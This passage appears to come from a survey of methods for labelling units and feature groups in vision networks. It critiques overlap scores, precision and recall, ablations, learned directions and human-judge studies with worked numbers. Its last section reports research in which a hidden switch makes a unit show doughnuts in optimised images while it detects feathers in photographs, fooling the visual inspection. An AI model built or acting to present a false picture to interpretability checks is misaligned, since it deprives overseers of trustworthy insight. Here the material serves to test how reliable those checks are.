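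The test shows that the patterns come from the network's activity, but it doesn't show whether the network uses one curve space or ten separate detectors. A ring of units that each respond to a narrow range of orientations also produces patterns that repeat several times per turn, because a narrow peak is made up of several waves of different frequencies. The ten units and the block can therefore be two descriptions of the same activity. The block is more compact and has no gaps between orientations.

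#### What DINOv3 adds

Fel and colleagues also applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model, to see how many dimensions its concepts need. They used a measure called stable rank, which is 1 if a block's activity lies along a single direction and rises as the activity spreads evenly over more directions. The stable rank levelled off between two and four, with an average of about three, even when they allowed each block 16 dimensions.

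In their blog post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe most concepts in vision models as two- to four-dimensional. But this figure is an average over about 32,000 blocks, which does not by itself show that most blocks fall in that range. They also count each block as a concept without asking people to name it. The result also depends on the version of the method, since one of the three versions spread its activity over far fewer of the available dimensions than the other two. Fel, Kowal and Byun say they would not call the figure "a final answer".

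DINOv3 is a self-supervised vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks trained as classifiers, so the estimate of two to four dimensions does not necessarily apply to them. Training on class labels might discard variation that DINOv3 keeps. For example, one DINOv3 block tracked the amount of sunlight falling on twelve 3D models, which would be of little use for telling a cow from a teapot. FALCON's results also differed greatly between supervised and self-supervised networks with the same layout.

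The method does carry over, as does the possibility that one label covers a continuous range of activity. The curve block shows this in an ImageNet classifier, though only for an early layer and a simple shape. Experiments on a classifier would be needed to tell whether it has a similar space for wheels seen from different angles.

### Where the methods would draw a group differently

All these methods allow a concept to involve several units, and most allow a unit to be part of several concepts. They depend on the researcher's choices, such as the activation threshold, number of clusters or block size. All except comparing weights also depend on the probe images. For example, units that always fire together on photographs of streets may not do so on photographs of wheels in a workshop.

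A hypothetical layer has five units. A and B are copies of each other and fire on clocks and on wheels seen from the side. C fires on mushrooms and on wheels seen from the side, D fires on the tarmac just below a wheel, and E fires on wheels seen at a slant. The table lists the groups each approach would probably find.

| Approach | Probable group | What a label would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Merging near-copies | A and B | Clocks and side-on wheels, so no single word fits |
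| Joint activation | A, B and C on side-on wheels without a road; A and B on clocks | The images that activate the whole group |
| Clustering by place | A, B, C and D in street photographs | The lower edge of a vehicle |
| Splitting unit A | A weighted mix of A, B and C for wheels, and of A and B for clocks | One direction each for wheels and clocks |
| Family of variants | A, B, C and E, if their other responses are ignored | Wheels, with the viewing angle as a further detail |
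| Block-sparse featurizer | A subspace that draws on A, B, C and E | Wheels, with the viewing angle as a position in the subspace |

These differences matter for removing the layer's response to wheels. Silencing A and B would also remove its response to clocks, while C and E would still fire on wheels. Silencing all four would remove the response to mushrooms as well. Removing only the wheel direction or subspace could preserve more of the other responses, if the method had separated them cleanly.

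## Checks against labelled images and interventions

To help decide whether the label "wheel" fits a group of units, a program can score how closely the group's activity matches the wheels that people have marked in a few thousand photographs. But to find out whether the classifier uses the group in the way the label suggests, researchers have to change the network or the image and measure the effect.

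### Hits and false alarms

Suppose 5% of the images in a test set contain a wheel, and a "wheel" group fires on 90% of these and on 10% of the others. For 10,000 images, that gives:

| | Group fires | Group is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No wheel | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of wheel images on which the group fires, is 450/500, or 90%. Precision, the share of firings that are on wheel images, is 450/1,400, or 32%. Intersection over union is 450/1,450, or 31%. Accuracy, the share of all images on which the group correctly indicates whether there is a wheel, is 90%, but a group that never fired would have an accuracy of 95%.

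Precision also depends on how common wheels are. With the same two firing rates, it would be 69% if a fifth of the images had wheels and 90% if half of them did. High precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show that precision will be high on ordinary photographs.

A picture made from the strongest responses hides the false alarms. Suppose the group's activation exceeds 5 on 150 of the wheel images and on no image without a wheel. The 16 strongest images then all show wheels, and a viewer would not see any of the 950 firings on images without one. Sixteen images drawn at random from all 1,400 firings would include about 11 without a wheel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, objected to showing only the strongest images for this reason. They found that the practice can favour images that are easy to interpret but not typical of the unit, and proposed judging a visualisation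 by how well it accounts for the whole range of a unit's activations.

Raising the threshold to 5 would keep only the firings with wheels. Precision would be 100%, but recall would drop to 30%. The later layers would still receive the weaker activations, so the label would describe only part of what the group passes on.

### Overlap with outlined concepts

The best-known way to automate this comparison comes from *Network Dissection*, in which Bau and colleagues scored units by where they fire as well as when. They combined several existing collections into Broden, a set of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most kinds of concept, the labels mark individual pixels. The method has four steps:

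1. Record the unit's activation map for every image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines of each concept.

If M is the set of pixels that the unit marks in an image and L is the set that the concept covers, the score is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

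where the sums run over the images. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, wheels cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both sets, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the label with the highest score.

A score of 0.04 is a low bar. If the marked pixels and the wheels cover equal areas, an overlap of 8% is enough to reach it. A unit that marked positions at random would average less than 0.005, so 0.04 shows a real association, but most of what the unit marks may still lie outside the wheels. The bar is low partly because each unit marks a fixed 0.5% of all positions, so it can't score much above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of the image area, however well it fits. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

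In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the later ones. One unit in an object classifier marks bicycle wheels, so wheel detectors of some kind exist. In the rotation test on AlexNet, the full rotation cut the number of matched concepts by 80%. Batch normalisation also reduced the number considerably, which matters here because the VGG16 with the published wheel group uses batch normalisation.

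The scores depend on the list of concepts. If no one has outlined a concept in Broden, a unit that detects it perfectly will score badly or be labeled as something similar. For example, the method labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". CIFAR-10 images have only class labels, so to score a network trained on them, someone would have to outline parts such as wheels by hand or shrink photographs from another collection to 32 by 32 pixels.

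### Concepts that need several units

Network Dissection looks for one unit per concept. Fong and Vedaldi asked how much better a combination of units would do. They kept the thresholds and trained a weight for each unit in a layer, so that the combination marks a pixel if

σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ]) > ½

Here Aₖ is the activation of unit k at that position, Tₖ is its threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if Aₖ exceeds Tₖ and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. They trained the weights for each of 682 concepts on one part of Broden and measured the overlap on another part, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

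On average, combinations of units did better than the best single unit in every category of concept. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, the overlap stopped improving at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units also contributed to several concepts.

Some of this improvement may come from the threshold. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so each colour covers an average of 9% of the area, and a unit that marks 0.5% of the area can cover only a small part of that. Sixteen units that fire in different places can mark up to 8%. But Fong and Vedaldi also used combinations to predict whether a concept was present anywhere in an image, using average activations and no threshold. Combinations did better than single units there too, and results for most categories stopped improving at around 50 units.

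This is good evidence that a combination of units matches most labels better than a single unit does, but it doesn't support grouping near-copies. A second copy would add nothing to the combination, so the 8 or 16 useful units must differ from one another. The weights also come from separate training on labelled images, and the network's later layers may combine the units quite differently.

Both methods are now mainly tools and baselines for newer ones. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares its results with those of Network Dissection and two versions of Net2Vec, one limited to 16 units. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, to raise the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177. For instance, the outlines of cats and dogs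 together serve as outlines for "animal".

They also preferred recall to intersection over union, because a unit that responds to two unrelated things gets a poor overlap score for each. The choice of measure changes the labels. One unit in ResNet-18 matched "house" best by overlap, with a score of 0.098, but matched "bandstand" best by recall, with 0.63, followed by "pavilion". Recall favours narrow labels, so a unit that responds to roofed buildings in general can be labelled as a rare type of building.

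### Measured error margins

Dalal and colleagues measured how often units fire without the thing they are supposed to detect (*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, 2024). They used a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise scenes, whose last hidden layer has 64 units. An automatic method had already labelled the units, choosing from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, they collected pictures from Google Images and counted how many pictures with and without the label activated the unit. They repeated the count with thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's highest activation.

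Three units had the label "skyscraper". The table gives the share of images on which each unit fired and the share on which all three fired.

| Units | Skyscrapers, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| All three | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |

Requiring all three units to activate above the 20% threshold removes most of the false alarms. If the units' false alarms were independent, about 1.2% of other images would activate all three. The measured rate is 3.0%, so the false alarms coincide more often than chance would predict. As with the mushroom pairs found through joint activation, the gain comes from the differences between the units, since adding exact copies of a unit would not remove any false alarms.

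There is less information about how many skyscrapers this misses, because the shares for skyscrapers are only for firings of any strength. The three units also fire together on more skyscrapers than unit 63 does, which couldn't happen if all the rows came from the same images.

Dalal and colleagues read these margins as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the label "buffet", 12.4% of other images activated the unit above the 20% threshold, so they conclude that at most about 12.4% of such detections are wrong. This confuses the false-positive rate with the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. The unit activates at any strength on 84% of buffet images, so it would pass the threshold on at most about 84 of them. It would also pass it on about 1,225 of the other images, so at least 94% of its detections would be wrong.

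The margins didn't always hold for new images either. On 1,050 pictures from the scene dataset ADE20K, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.3% to 5.2% for "building" but rose to 25.8% for "buffet". At this threshold, false alarms were significantly rarer on ADE20K than on Google Images for 15 of the 33 labels. A final test on all thresholds together gave a very strong result, but it included only cases that had already passed the first test.

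### Testing the scores themselves

Photographs with hand-drawn outlines exist for only a limited list of concepts. CoSy, a method by Kopf and colleagues, avoids this limit by giving a unit's label to a text-to-image model. It then runs the generated pictures through the classifier and compares the unit's activations with those on ordinary validation photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph, so 0.5 is chance. The other is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two sets, divided by the spread of its activations on the photographs.

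They first tried CoSy on output units, whose labels are known because each one stands for a class. Across four networks, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50:

- INVERT, which picks the annotated concept that the unit separates best from everything else, scored 0.96. It chooses labels by their AUC, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.
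- CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from a list of words, scored 0.95.
- MILAN, which writes free descriptions, scored 0.44. Some of its labels, such as "similar patterns", are hard to turn into a picture.

Scores generally fell in the lower layers of a ResNet18, where MILAN and FALCON (the captioning method used for jointly active units) were close to chance. The published wheel and leg groups are in the middle of their network, so there is more reason to doubt automatic labels for them than labels for the last layers.

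A label that is too narrow can also get a high CoSy score. Suppose a unit responds equally to all vehicles, and 2% of the control photographs contain one. The label "fire engine" would get an AUC of 0.99, because every generated fire engine activates the unit and almost none of the control photographs do.

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests to check scoring methods for this kind of failure. In the missing labels test, they take the correct label for a unit and delete half of its marks at random, so that, for example, only half of the wheels are still marked as wheels. In the extra labels test, they double the number of marks by adding random ones. Both changes make the label worse, so a reliable score should fall. They applied the tests to 18 scores in eight settings with vision and language models, and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell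 noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell. It uses "precision" and "recall" in the detector sense, which is the reverse of how Oikarinen and colleagues use them.

| Score | Half of the marks missing | Twice as many marks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, as in checks of top images | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
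| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1, a combination of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |

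Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a unit fires on exactly the 500 wheel images out of 10,000, deleting half of the wheel labels lowers intersection over union from 1 to 0.5. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) falls only to 0.99, because the 250 wheel images without labels are a small share of the 9,750 unlabelled images. With wheels in only 10 images, the AUC would fall by 0.0003, less than the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues require.

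The first row matters most for group pictures, because checking whether the strongest images show wheels measures only precision. Sixteen photographs of wheels would fit the labels "wheel", "vehicle part" and "object" equally well.

In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions to measure how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and the top-images check 0.67. The researchers regard passing their two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

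### Units with the same label and different jobs

Labels can also be used to look for redundancy, by starting from meaning and not from weights. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collected about 30 image crops that strongly activate each unit and ran them through a model such as CLIP. The model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and crops with similar content get similar lists. The average of a unit's lists, ϑ, stands for its meaning. For a layer with m units, they define redundancy as

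R = (1/m) Σₖ maxⱼ≠ₖ cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ)

The score is the average similarity between each unit and its closest neighbour in meaning. Larger networks such as ResNet101 scored higher, as did a VGG-13 trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages the network to develop units that can replace one another.

A high score doesn't mean the units are interchangeable. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that must distinguish the two animals may use them very differently. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they found more than a hundred units related to dogs. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so these units probably separate one breed from another, and merging them would remove that distinction.

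Units with the same label may or may not be exact copies, so a search by label can't replace the search by weights.

### Removing a whole group

Interventions test whether a group has the effect its label implies. The simplest is to set the units to zero, but testing them one at a time can easily give a false negative if they are redundant. Suppose a picture scores 9 for "truck" and 7 for "ship", and eight identical units each add 0.5 to the truck score. Removing one unit lowers the truck score to 8.5, and the answer is still "truck". Someone who tested each unit separately would never see the class change and might conclude that none of them matters. Removing all eight lowers the truck score to 5, and the answer becomes "ship".

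The group's boundary matters for the same reason. If the merging threshold left four more near-copies outside the group, they would still supply part of the signal, and the group would look less important than it is.

Setting a group's activation to zero can change the classifier's output even on images without the labelled concept. If the activation is 10 on wheels and 4 everywhere else, setting it to zero also removes the 4 that later layers normally receive. Replacing the activation with its average over many images avoids much of this problem. Another test is to record the group's activations on a picture with wheels and insert them while the classifier processes the same picture without wheels. If the label is right and the classifier uses the group, the truck score should rise.

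The skin cancer experiment by Dreyer and colleagues shows how an incomplete removal can mislead. In a VGG-16 that separated melanoma from other skin conditions, they found units labelled as responding to things that should not affect the diagnosis, such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They removed all 40 of these units from the 512 in the second-to-last layer. The network became slightly more accurate on clean images but remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Retraining with artificially added artefacts reduced the sensitivity far more.

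The 40 labels may have been correct, but information about redness evidently also reached the output through other units. These may have been unlabelled near-copies or units that mixed redness with something else. An engineer who relied on the labels would have thought the problem was solved.

Massidda and Bacciu compared removing a larger group of units with removing only part of it. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they grouped 27 units from several layers that matched six clothing-related concepts. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the classes where it fell most. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

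| All 27 clothing units removed | Loss | Only the "jersey" units removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing store | 8 | Clothing store | 5 |
| Gift shop | 6 | Gift shop | 5 |
| Dressing room | 5 | Fabric store | 4 |
| Fabric store | 3 | Hardware store | 3 |
| Closet | 3 | Castle | 2 |

Removing the whole group did more damage, and the classes affected were more closely related to clothes. That fits the label, but removing more units would usually do more damage whatever they detect. A random set of 27 units from the same layers would have been a better control. The group's members also share a topic rather than a function, so the result supports groups in general but not equivalent groups.

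### Removing part of the image

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) change the image and measure the response of units in the last layer before the class scores. For each image, they rank the units by how much each adds to the winning class's score, then count how many of the top units are needed to give the same answer with all others set to zero. The median was one unit out of 2,048 in a ResNet-50 and three out of 768 in a vision transformer.

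This shows that the selected units are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. If two units are near-copies, the first may be enough to determine the answer, and the method then leaves out the second. Geng and colleagues found many units that were often active but seldom selected. One unit in the transformer was active in 78% of the images of a class and selected in 10%. Redundancy could explain some of these cases, but so could a small contribution to the answer.

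To connect a selected unit to something visible, they draw a heat map of the areas that drive it, put boxes around the strongest areas, and blur what is inside. If the unit's activation stays above a threshold, they enlarge the boxes and try again. The threshold is the lowest activation at which the unit had been selected for any training image of that class. (Some units in the transformer work through negative activations, for which the rule runs the other way.)

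They tested this on 100 images per network. In 274 of 276 transformer cases (99.3%) and 116 of 129 ResNet-50 cases (89.9%), they found a region that switched the unit off when blurred. As a control, they blurred randomly placed rectangles of about the same area, with the same number of tries. This worked in 81.4% of the ResNet cases, so most of the success in the ResNet came from blurring a large part of the picture. The median successful region in the ResNet covered 46% of the image with the heat map and 61% without it, compared with 24% and 28% in the transformer.

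A region that covers half of a photograph can hold a whole truck, so a result like this can't show that the unit responds to the wheels in particular. A unit just above its threshold will also switch off after a small loss of activation, even if the most important part of the picture is still there. Geng and colleagues add that the blur itself makes the image unusual, so the unit may be reacting to the blur rather than to the missing content.

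Their examples also show why one label per unit is not enough. One ResNet unit responded to both fox ears and church tops, which are triangular, and a second unit also responded to fox ears.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Interventions on single units assume that the units which reveal a concept are also the right ones to change. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain why these can be different directions. Suppose a layer has two units. Wheels raise only the first, and road surface raises both equally:

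(x₁, x₂) = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1)

Here α is the amount of wheel and β the amount of road. Since x₁ − x₂ = α, the decoding direction for wheels is (1, −1). But adding a wheel to the picture changes the activations by (1, 0), which is the encoding direction.

If a researcher tests the effect of wheels by pushing the activations along (1, −1), the push adds two units of wheel and removes one unit of road, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1). A change in the truck score could come from either the wheels or the road. Setting the first unit to zero has a similar problem, because it removes that unit's response to both. Pushing along (1, 0) changes only the wheels.

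Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together from images without concept labels. They find decoding directions by sorting image patches into clusters, with each patch belonging to only a few. If z is the value that a decoding direction gives for a patch and x is the patch's list of activations, the basic estimate of the encoding direction is

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

which measures how much each unit typically changes when z rises by one. Their own estimator builds on the same idea. They also use the network's later layers during training, so that patches for which a concept is uncertain tend to go with uncertain predictions.

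Doumanoglou and colleagues name the directions afterwards using Network Dissection's overlap scores, so the names depend on the same list of concepts. To test a direction's influence, they shift the activations along the encoding direction and record the change in a class's probability. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 0 means the concept has no consistent effect. They count a direction as influential only if its effect differs significantly from that of random directions. In synthetic data with known directions, the method recovered the correct pairs. In real networks, its directions often matched labelled concepts substantially better than those from two standard methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation.

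A group of near-copies may therefore be good for detecting wheels without containing everything that changes when a wheel appears. Units outside the group may carry part of the same information, as they seem to have done in the skin cancer network.

### What a lower truck score leaves open

Completely removing the group and seeing a clear effect still can't show whether the group detects wheels, the road, or trucks as a whole. These explanations predict the same result on ordinary photographs, so the test needs pictures for which they predict different results. The table gives the predicted effect on the truck score of removing the group.

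| Image | If the group detects wheels | If it detects road surface | If it detects whole trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Truck on a road, wheels painted over | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Truck on grass | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Wheel on a plain background | Falls | No change | No change |

Chen and colleagues' merging experiments can't distinguish between these columns. Merging keeps the group's signal in the network, so accuracy should stay about the same whatever the signal represents.

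The most direct test combines a change to the image with a change to the group. Suppose a picture of a truck scores 9 for "truck", and painting over the wheels lowers this to 6. One can then run the painted picture again with the group's activations set to their values on the original. If the score rises to 8, the group accounts for two of the three points that the wheels contributed. If it stays at 6, the wheels influence the classifier through something other than the group, even if the group fires on every wheel in the test set. The paint itself may affect the score, so the test also needs a control with the paint elsewhere on the truck.

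## Tests with human judges

Chen and colleagues picked the photographs, made the pictures and wrote the headings "wheel" and "legs" themselves. They do not report asking anyone else what the pictures showed. Headings written this way are prone to confirmation bias, and even images for random directions can seem to share a theme. One researcher's label is therefore weak evidence until people who do not know it have tried to name the same group.

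### Four tasks for a judge

A judge can name a unit from its images, or say whether a proposed name fits. If several people name the same unit independently, researchers can measure how closely the names agree. Judges can also predict which new images will activate the unit. The table relates these tasks to the four strengths of alignment, using the wheel group as the example.

| Task | Fires when a wheel is present | Fires only when a wheel is present | Classifier uses the group as evidence of wheels | People reach the name independently |
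|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the group | No | For the images shown | No | No, with a single judge |
| Accepting a proposed name | No | For the images shown | No | No |
| Agreeing with other people's names | No | For the images shown | No | Yes |
| Predicting responses to new images | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the prediction task can reveal wheels that don't activate the group, provided the new images include such wheels and people base their predictions on the label. But people may also predict correctly by matching colours or textures, without thinking of a word.

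FALCON's crowdworkers did only the easiest of these tasks, accepting proposed words.

### Naming without suggestions

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues had five people name what a bird classifier responds to. The layer they studied had 4,096 units, too many to go through by hand, so they trained a small add-on network for each of twelve species. Each network reproduces the species' score from five combined features, each of which draws on many units. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of these features that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, and drew a heat map for each feature. This gave 1,502 heat maps from 691 photographs.

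The annotators saw all the maps for a species together, without knowing which combined feature each map came from. They sorted the maps into their own groups, named each group, and could leave out any map that made no sense to them.

For most species, the five annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background, and others had too few similar maps to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which maps to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that nobody did. Whether a map gets a name therefore seems to depend more on the map than on the person.

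They agreed less on the names themselves. The table gives averages over pairs of annotators.

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Maps that both people named, as a share of those that either named | 79% |
| Maps in groups that match one to one, as a share of those both named | 78% |
| The same, if one person's group may match several of the other's | 91% |
| Maps in one-to-one matches whose group names mean the same | 57% |
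| The same, if one name may cover only part of the other | 98% |

The last figure counts "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible. Under the stricter standard, and counting only maps that both people had named, two people put a map in matching groups with equivalent names about 44% of the time (0.78 × 0.57).

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not correct these figures for chance, which matters when there are few groups. With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88% of the Black-capped Vireo photographs was the single word "eye". If two people each put 90% of the maps into one large group at random, about 81% of the maps would be in both large groups.

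The names also only partly matched the combined features. Roughly two thirds of the maps in an annotator's group came from the same combined feature, but only about half of the named maps from a combined feature ended up in the same group. A single label per combined feature would often have been wrong, even though training had pushed the five combined features to be independent of one another.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

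In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced naming with a task that has a correct answer. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

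The study tested whether optimised images are more useful than photographs for working out what units in InceptionV1 detect. To make an optimised image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation. Many researchers had used such images to work out what units detect.

Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with optimised images. Without any examples, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. When participants saw only one strongly activating example and no contrast images, accuracy dropped to 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimised image.

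People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not. Units that researchers had picked for their clear optimised images were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that hand-picked examples such as the wheel group are typical, though the task used only extreme images. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants found the right answer, so people can predict a unit's response even when its images suggest no obvious concept.

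#### Larger networks and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to nine networks and 767 units. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

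When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, and slightly worse on the two most recent designs. The results give no evidence that units are easier to understand in larger networks, which might have been able to give each feature its own unit.

The most important result for labels comes from a harder version of the task, in which Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples for two of the networks but asked about less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, they took these photographs from the 99th percentile, where only about one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell steeply, and with optimised images as examples it was close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one. A test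 of the "wheel" label would therefore need to include photographs of trucks and cars that activate the group only moderately.

### Units against learned directions

These experiments all concerned single units. The closest thing to a human test of feature groups is in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026). The paper compares single units with directions that combine many units of the same layer, in a ResNet50 and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet.

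For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's list of activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns with no negative entries. This gave ten directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. One group of participants did the prediction task for units and another did it for directions.

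They also noticed a flaw in the task. If the contrast images all show monkeys and one of the two new photographs is a monkey, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. In the second and third experiments, they therefore took the contrast images from the same ImageNet categories as the examples, or from related ones.

| Experiment | Network | Contrast images | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
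|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the experiments successfully. The advantage of directions over units was statistically significant in each experiment and grew towards the later layers. If people either know the answer or guess between two options, an accuracy of p means that they know the answer in a fraction 2p − 1 of the trials. In Experiment II, that fraction was 52% for units and 70% for directions.

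The directions also influenced the class scores at least as much as the units did, so unimportance does not explain why they were easier to understand. But Colin and colleagues did not include random directions in the comparison. They fitted ten directions to each unit's strongest images and kept the most prominent one, and that selection alone could make the images more alike. Applying the same selection to random directions would show how much of the gain comes from the selection.

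Participants would find a group of exact copies no easier or harder than a single unit, so any real gain must come from combining units that respond differently, as with the mushroom pairs and the skyscraper units. The result therefore does not support IFM's merging of near-copies.

### Correct answers without understanding

A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurately people can answer by elimination. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

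Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found scores of 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer does better. It is about 26 points above its baseline, while the ResNet-50 is 23 points above.

The 2026 study therefore used two tasks in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heat maps showing where a feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the last layer of each of six vision transformers. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

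| Network | Learned from | Click score (chance is 50) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

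A language model scored how similar the descriptions were, with 1 for identical meaning. The score isn't corrected for chance, so it is useful only for comparing networks. A score of 0.519 doesn't mean that people agreed half of the time.

People did better on both tasks with ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, than with the four general-purpose networks of the same size, which is mildly encouraging for attempts to label features in classifiers. But people were most confident about DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least. A researcher's confidence that a group shows wheels, for example, is therefore poor evidence that others would describe it the same way.

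Features that were active in small areas were easier to locate and describe. Across the six networks, the correlation between how concentrated the features were and the click score was 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relation among individual units and found nothing reliable. The new correlation is based on only six networks, and the participants saw the heat maps, so a small highlighted area may have helped them directly. In the pictures of truck parts, too, a small highlighted area is easy to name, whether or not the name describes what the group responds to.

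### Can optimised images be trusted?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that an optimised image contains only what a unit responds to, by building networks in which it fails completely. This assumption makes optimised images seem less ambiguous than photographs. A photograph of a truck, for example, contains a road, a cabin and wheels, any of which the unit might respond to.

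Researchers added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from optimised images 99.49% of the time. They used it as a switch, so that a new unit could respond to feathers in photographs and to doughnuts in optimised images. Anyone who made an optimised image for this unit would see doughnuts and mislabel the unit. Rewiring the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

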